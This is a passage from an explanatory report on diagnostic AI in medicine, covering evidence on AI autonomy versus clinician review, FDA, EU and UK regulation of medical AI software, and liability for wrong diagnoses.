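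Some experiments support giving AI more autonomy. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians who could consult it. In the study by Everett and colleagues, neither group of physicians with AI outscored the AI alone. Advocates of autonomy can also point to places with too few doctors, where requiring a physician's approval may make patients wait weeks or leave them without care.

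But in both experiments, the AI received a written case with facts that someone else had already collected. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that the evidence for autonomy has to come from patients whose problem nobody has yet defined, and who may be frightened and unable to describe it well. In the AMIE study, the clinic had already triaged the patients, yet the AI's first suggestion was right only 56% of the time. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* also argues that a high average can hide rare but serious harm, and cites the harmful advice from the first version of AI Consult as an example.

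How often clinicians wrongly overrule the AI can also change. Suppose the AI's error rate is 1% and clinicians catch half of its errors. If a second clinician had to confirm every decision to overrule the AI, and this prevented 90% of the wrong overrides without blocking any correct ones, about 7 errors per 1,000 would remain, compared with 10 from the AI alone. Real second opinions would work less well, but the example shows that a poor result from one form of review is not a reason to abandon review altogether.

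Software could also do some of the checking. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* describes a test in which one model gave advice and one or two "Guardian" models looked for harmful suggestions and revised them. This reduced harm, but according to the study, clinicians are more likely to accept a model's errors when the model is usually right. A hospital that adds such a check should therefore measure again how many of the remaining errors its clinicians catch.

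Letting software decide alone is easiest to justify when the task is narrow, a trial has tested the tool without a clinician, and uncertain cases go to a person. Some retinal screening software comes close to meeting these conditions, since it answers one question and can reject an unreadable photograph. Even then, one faulty update could cause the same mistake in every clinic that uses the software, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes. Clinicians should therefore keep checking a random sample of the cases the software decides alone, including patients it has cleared.

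## Regulation and liability

Whether a company must prove that its diagnostic software works before selling it depends mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device. American, European and British regulators all start from the software's intended use. Software sold to detect pneumonia is a device, but a general-purpose LLM that does the same task may not be one. OpenAI, for instance, states that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement is relevant but not decisive, because regulators can also consider how a company advertises a product and what the product does.

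In the United States, makers of medical devices must follow FDA rules on quality control and injury reporting, and most diagnostic devices also need FDA authorisation before sale. None of these requirements apply to software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

### The US exemption for decision support

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. The FDA reissued its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

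1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without dictating a specific diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

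The first criterion excludes image detectors. The third excludes software for patients, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that patient-facing functions can be devices. The fourth matters a great deal for an LLM that reads a doctor's notes and suggests diagnoses.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and what validation showed. The output should also give the relevant patient facts and identify what is unknown. The agency considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because urgency leaves clinicians less time to weigh other information. Its earlier guidance treated urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion. The new version moves it to the fourth, although the National Law Review found a leftover passage that still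 applies the old rule.

The new guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single answer. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) interprets the change as part of a move to let more products reach the market without FDA review.

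| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulatory events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a report, with a diagnosis, from findings a radiologist has made | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a treatment pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
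| Suggests one diagnosis from symptoms and test values when alternatives are highly improbable | Makes a definitive diagnosis from images or heart traces |

The last example in the left-hand column requires somebody to judge that the alternatives are highly improbable. If the software makes that judgment, the exemption depends on the software's calibration. An overconfident model will dismiss alternatives too readily and present a single diagnosis when it should offer several. The FDA would not normally have examined that model before sale.

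FDA guidance classes software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. Epic's sepsis models fit that description, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted them before the FDA authorised its first AI sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. Hospitals can therefore come to rely on a tool before the FDA has reviewed it, even when the guidance clearly covers it.

### Whether clinicians can review the advice

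The fourth criterion concerns whether the software makes it possible for clinicians to review its advice, but patients are protected only if clinicians actually do so. The AI-trained doctors in the Pakistan trial had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Describing the validation results doesn't solve this, because a doctor can't use them to determine whether the tool is wrong about a particular patient.

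The FDA is right that urgency makes independent review harder, but its examples concern urgent conditions rather than clinicians who are short of time. A family doctor with a full waiting room may have two minutes to check a recommendation about chronic back pain. The software could still fall outside device regulation because the condition isn't urgent. Developers have little control over the length of appointments, so hospitals and clinics have to deal with this problem.

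The radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice more often when they saw a ranked list than when they saw one diagnosis. This is a reason not to treat a list as a safeguard, and it counts against another assumption behind the third criterion, that a list of options leaves the clinician freer than a single answer.

A stricter rule would require developers to show that clinicians catch a reasonable share of the tool's errors in the time they normally have. This would test independent review much better, but it would also require a clinician study for every drug-interaction checker and guideline search, which would defeat the purpose of the exemption. One compromise would be to require such studies only for software that suggests diagnoses where a mistake could cause serious harm.

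### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI is hard to regulate as a device because users can ask it almost anything and its answers vary. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions about how the agency should evaluate such devices. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA adds on its web page that the paper neither proposes a policy change nor addresses whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

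The paper rates risk by a function's autonomy and by the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. A function may provide information, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision or act alone. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) illustrates differences in harm with two autonomous functions. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Providing information alone can also be high-risk, for example when a chatbot advises someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department.

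The FDA would ask for more evidence as risk rises, but it has not specified how much. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington notes that the FDA's discussion paper also leaves open which functions count as devices and how its axes relate to the three existing risk classes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for objective criteria with worked examples, but warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk.

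#### "Talk to your doctor"

Many chatbots tell users to consult a doctor. The FDA doubts that this notice makes the advice less directive, and the Chamber agrees. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice can become more directive by being more specific or personal, even without words such as "should".

The agency's doubt is reasonable. The advice to rest in a dark room with a suspected migraine gave the Oxford participant a reason not to seek help, and a standard notice at the end would have done little to change that. However, no experiment described here compared the same advice with and without a notice, so the size of any effect is unknown.

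The FDA is also considering how to judge whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. It would count unnecessary referrals as well as missed emergencies, because otherwise a developer could pass a safety test with a product that sends every user to the emergency department.

#### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA's discussion paper suggests assessing generative AI in two stages, loosely modelled on a doctor's exams and supervised practice. In the first, the developer would test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on a set of skills. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas, including recognising emergencies, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when a question is reworded. False confidence about disputed or outdated information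 would count as a safety failure, although most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined do not penalise it.

The second stage would test the product under clinical conditions. Depending on the risk, the developer might use past patients' data, a silent trial, actors playing patients, clinicians' reviews of real cases or a prospective study. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel's consensus or "a median clinician in practice".

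The comparison with medical training has limits. A doctor who passes an exam has usually also learned to examine patients and to notice when someone looks ill, so passing is also evidence of skills the exam doesn't test. An LLM can pass the same exam without those skills. A model can also change overnight, which a doctor doesn't. The second stage therefore matters more for software than for doctors.

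The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that the two stages amount to the verification and validation that device makers already perform. Her more basic criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how a developer should specify what a product with variable outputs is supposed to do, although any pass mark has to come from that specification.

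#### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorisation if a company monitors its product more closely afterwards. The company might repeat the original tests periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for a decline in performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly supports this approach. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a product in one population, while monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted.

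This is a good argument for monitoring, but a weaker one for reducing the evidence required before sale. Monitoring detects harm only after patients have been exposed to it, and only if somebody learns what happened to them. A hospital can compare sepsis scores with later diagnoses, but the company behind a home chatbot usually doesn't find out whether a user the chatbot reassured ended up in intensive care. Lenz adds that the FDA may need new powers to enforce the monitoring, and that it has been reluctant to accept less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring of other devices, even though its own guidance allows this.

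Hospitals would have to do part of the monitoring. In earlier comments to the FDA, reported by 24x7, the American Hospital Association asked the agency to focus monitoring on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' limited infrastructure and resources.

Regulation is also harder because many products run on a model owned by a different company. Under the paper's approach, the device maker would remain responsible for the finished product, while the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about training data, known failures and planned updates. The information would help reviewers but would not stop an update from changing the device, so the device maker would still need a contract that gives it notice of updates and control over them.

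#### What has happened since August

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments offering widely varied advice. No draft guidance had followed by late November. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, because the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance documents only years later.

Congress may act separately. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, that Senator Bill Cassidy released on 29 October. The bill would create standard datasets for testing medical AI and a risk-based FDA review of software. It would also convene a public meeting to recommend how developers, clinicians, hospitals and insurers should share liability. Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of the year, so the bill will need another sponsor.

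### Faster routes to patients

According to MedTech Dive, no device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a clinician-supervised product with an LLM function. The two sources may define generative AI differently. Innolitics describes UpDoc as using an LLM to handle the conversation with the patient, while a fixed protocol governs the medical decision.

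The FDA has given a handful of generative AI products, including radiology tools, its Breakthrough designation, which is for devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or severely disabling conditions. The designation brings priority review and more contact with FDA staff, but it is not an authorisation. The phrase "FDA Breakthrough" in an advertisement is not proof that the tool is accurate.

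In December 2025, the FDA announced a separate pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), for digital products that help manage chronic conditions, including heart disease, diabetes and mental illness. The agency can choose not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while participating companies collect patient data and share it with the agency. The pilot runs alongside a Medicare payment scheme that rewards improvements in patients' health.

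One participant, Limbic, makes AI for mental healthcare. According to Innolitics, Limbic has published a randomised, double-blind evaluation of its therapy agents, but the public record does not show exactly what evidence the FDA reviewed before accepting the company. The pilot is a small test of the exchange proposed in the discussion paper. Its value will depend on whether the FDA publishes results for patients who got worse or dropped out, as well as for those who improved.

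### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU regulates diagnostic AI under the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions normally falls into at least class IIa, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Most diagnostic AI must therefore meet the requirements of both laws, which the notified body can check in one procedure.

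Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

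In the US, software can be exempt from regulation if a clinician is able to review its advice, whereas in the EU, regulated software must have effective oversight. The European approach is safer in principle because someone checks the design first. But awareness of automation bias did not protect the doctors in the Pakistan trial, so a notified body should ask for evidence that users catch mistakes, not just a paragraph in the manual about the bias.

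These duties do not yet apply to diagnostic devices. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by purpose, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Medical device law applies in the meantime. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most of its requirements would apply to them only through device legislation.

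Great Britain still regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. These regulations are based on older EU rules that place much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers can certify their own products. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a supervised programme for testing how the rules apply to new AI products. In September 2025, the government set up a national commission to advise on new rules. NHS organisations that introduce clinical software must follow a separate safety standard that requires a hazard log and a named clinical safety officer.

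### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

Authorisation determines whether a company may sell a tool, but not who compensates a patient harmed by it. In the US, state law mostly governs compensation. A patient can sue a clinician for care below the standard of a reasonably competent peer, a hospital for negligence in choosing or maintaining a tool, or a developer for a defective product.

Provider groups want developers to take more of the responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they lobbied the FDA in October to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. In a brief summarised by Mintz, the American Medical Association warns that unclear rules could leave physicians blamed even when they could not properly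 oversee an AI system or overrule it.

The argument for making developers responsible for performance is strong for faults that only they can find or fix, such as a flaw in the training data or an unannounced update. The FDA can only set duties for device makers and cannot decide a malpractice case, but those duties would still help patients indirectly, because a court could treat a breach as evidence of negligence.

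Developers can reply that they do not control how hospitals use their products. A hospital might choose an unsuitable alert threshold or skip local tuning, as Epic accused the Michigan researchers of doing. A clinician might also ignore a company's warning about a product's weakness. US courts have long held that makers of prescription drugs and many devices usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor. That defence is harder to apply when a chatbot advises a patient directly, because no doctor is involved.

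FDA clearance does not reliably protect developers from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed injury claims under state law over a device cleared through the 510(k) pathway, the route most AI devices take. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked many such claims for devices that had gone through the FDA's stricter premarket approval. A patient harmed by a typical AI device can therefore sue its maker, but still has to prove a defect, which is difficult when the software's workings are secret and may have changed since the injury.

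#### Clinicians who follow or overrule software

Courts have decided very few cases about diagnostic AI. In older cases about medical software, they have generally applied ordinary negligence law, so the clinician's conduct matters more than whether the software was right. A doctor can't excuse an obvious mistake by blaming the software, and overruling the software isn't negligent in itself.

Jurors may judge a radiologist more harshly for dismissing a correct AI finding. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the US public to judge a hypothetical radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the radiologist had not used AI, 56% found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 73% when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. When AI had also missed the bleed, the figure was 50%, not clearly different from the result without AI. Participants made brief online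 judgements without lawyers or jury deliberation, so real verdicts could differ.

Even so, the result gives radiologists a reason to follow alarms they believe are false. In the screening example at the start, a radiologist who followed every alarm would never dismiss a true one but would send 99 healthy people for further tests. Hospitals can reduce this pressure by having radiologists record why they overruled an alarm, and lawyers can show a jury how often the alarm is wrong.

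Patients in the EU will soon find it easier to sue developers. A revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and in some complex cases they will be able to presume that a product was defective. The directive doesn't change the rules on medical negligence, which each country sets.

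### What hospitals are expected to do

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals:

- give named people responsibility for AI, with written policies
- protect patients' data and tell patients about AI where appropriate
- check tools for risks and bias before and during use
- monitor their performance and report safety problems confidentially
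- train staff in how to use them and what their limits are

The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose accreditation just for ignoring it. A patient's lawyer might still use it in court to show what a careful hospital would have done. Smaller hospitals will find it hardest to follow because they have fewer specialists to test tools and fewer patients whose cases could reveal errors.

Before buying a tool, a hospital can also use the contract to require the supplier to announce updates, share known faults, keep records of each output and pay for harm caused by defects. Without those records, neither side may be able to show what the software displayed when the clinician made the decision. The hospital cannot use the contract to avoid liability for its own mistakes, such as setting an alert threshold badly or giving clinicians too little time to check the result.
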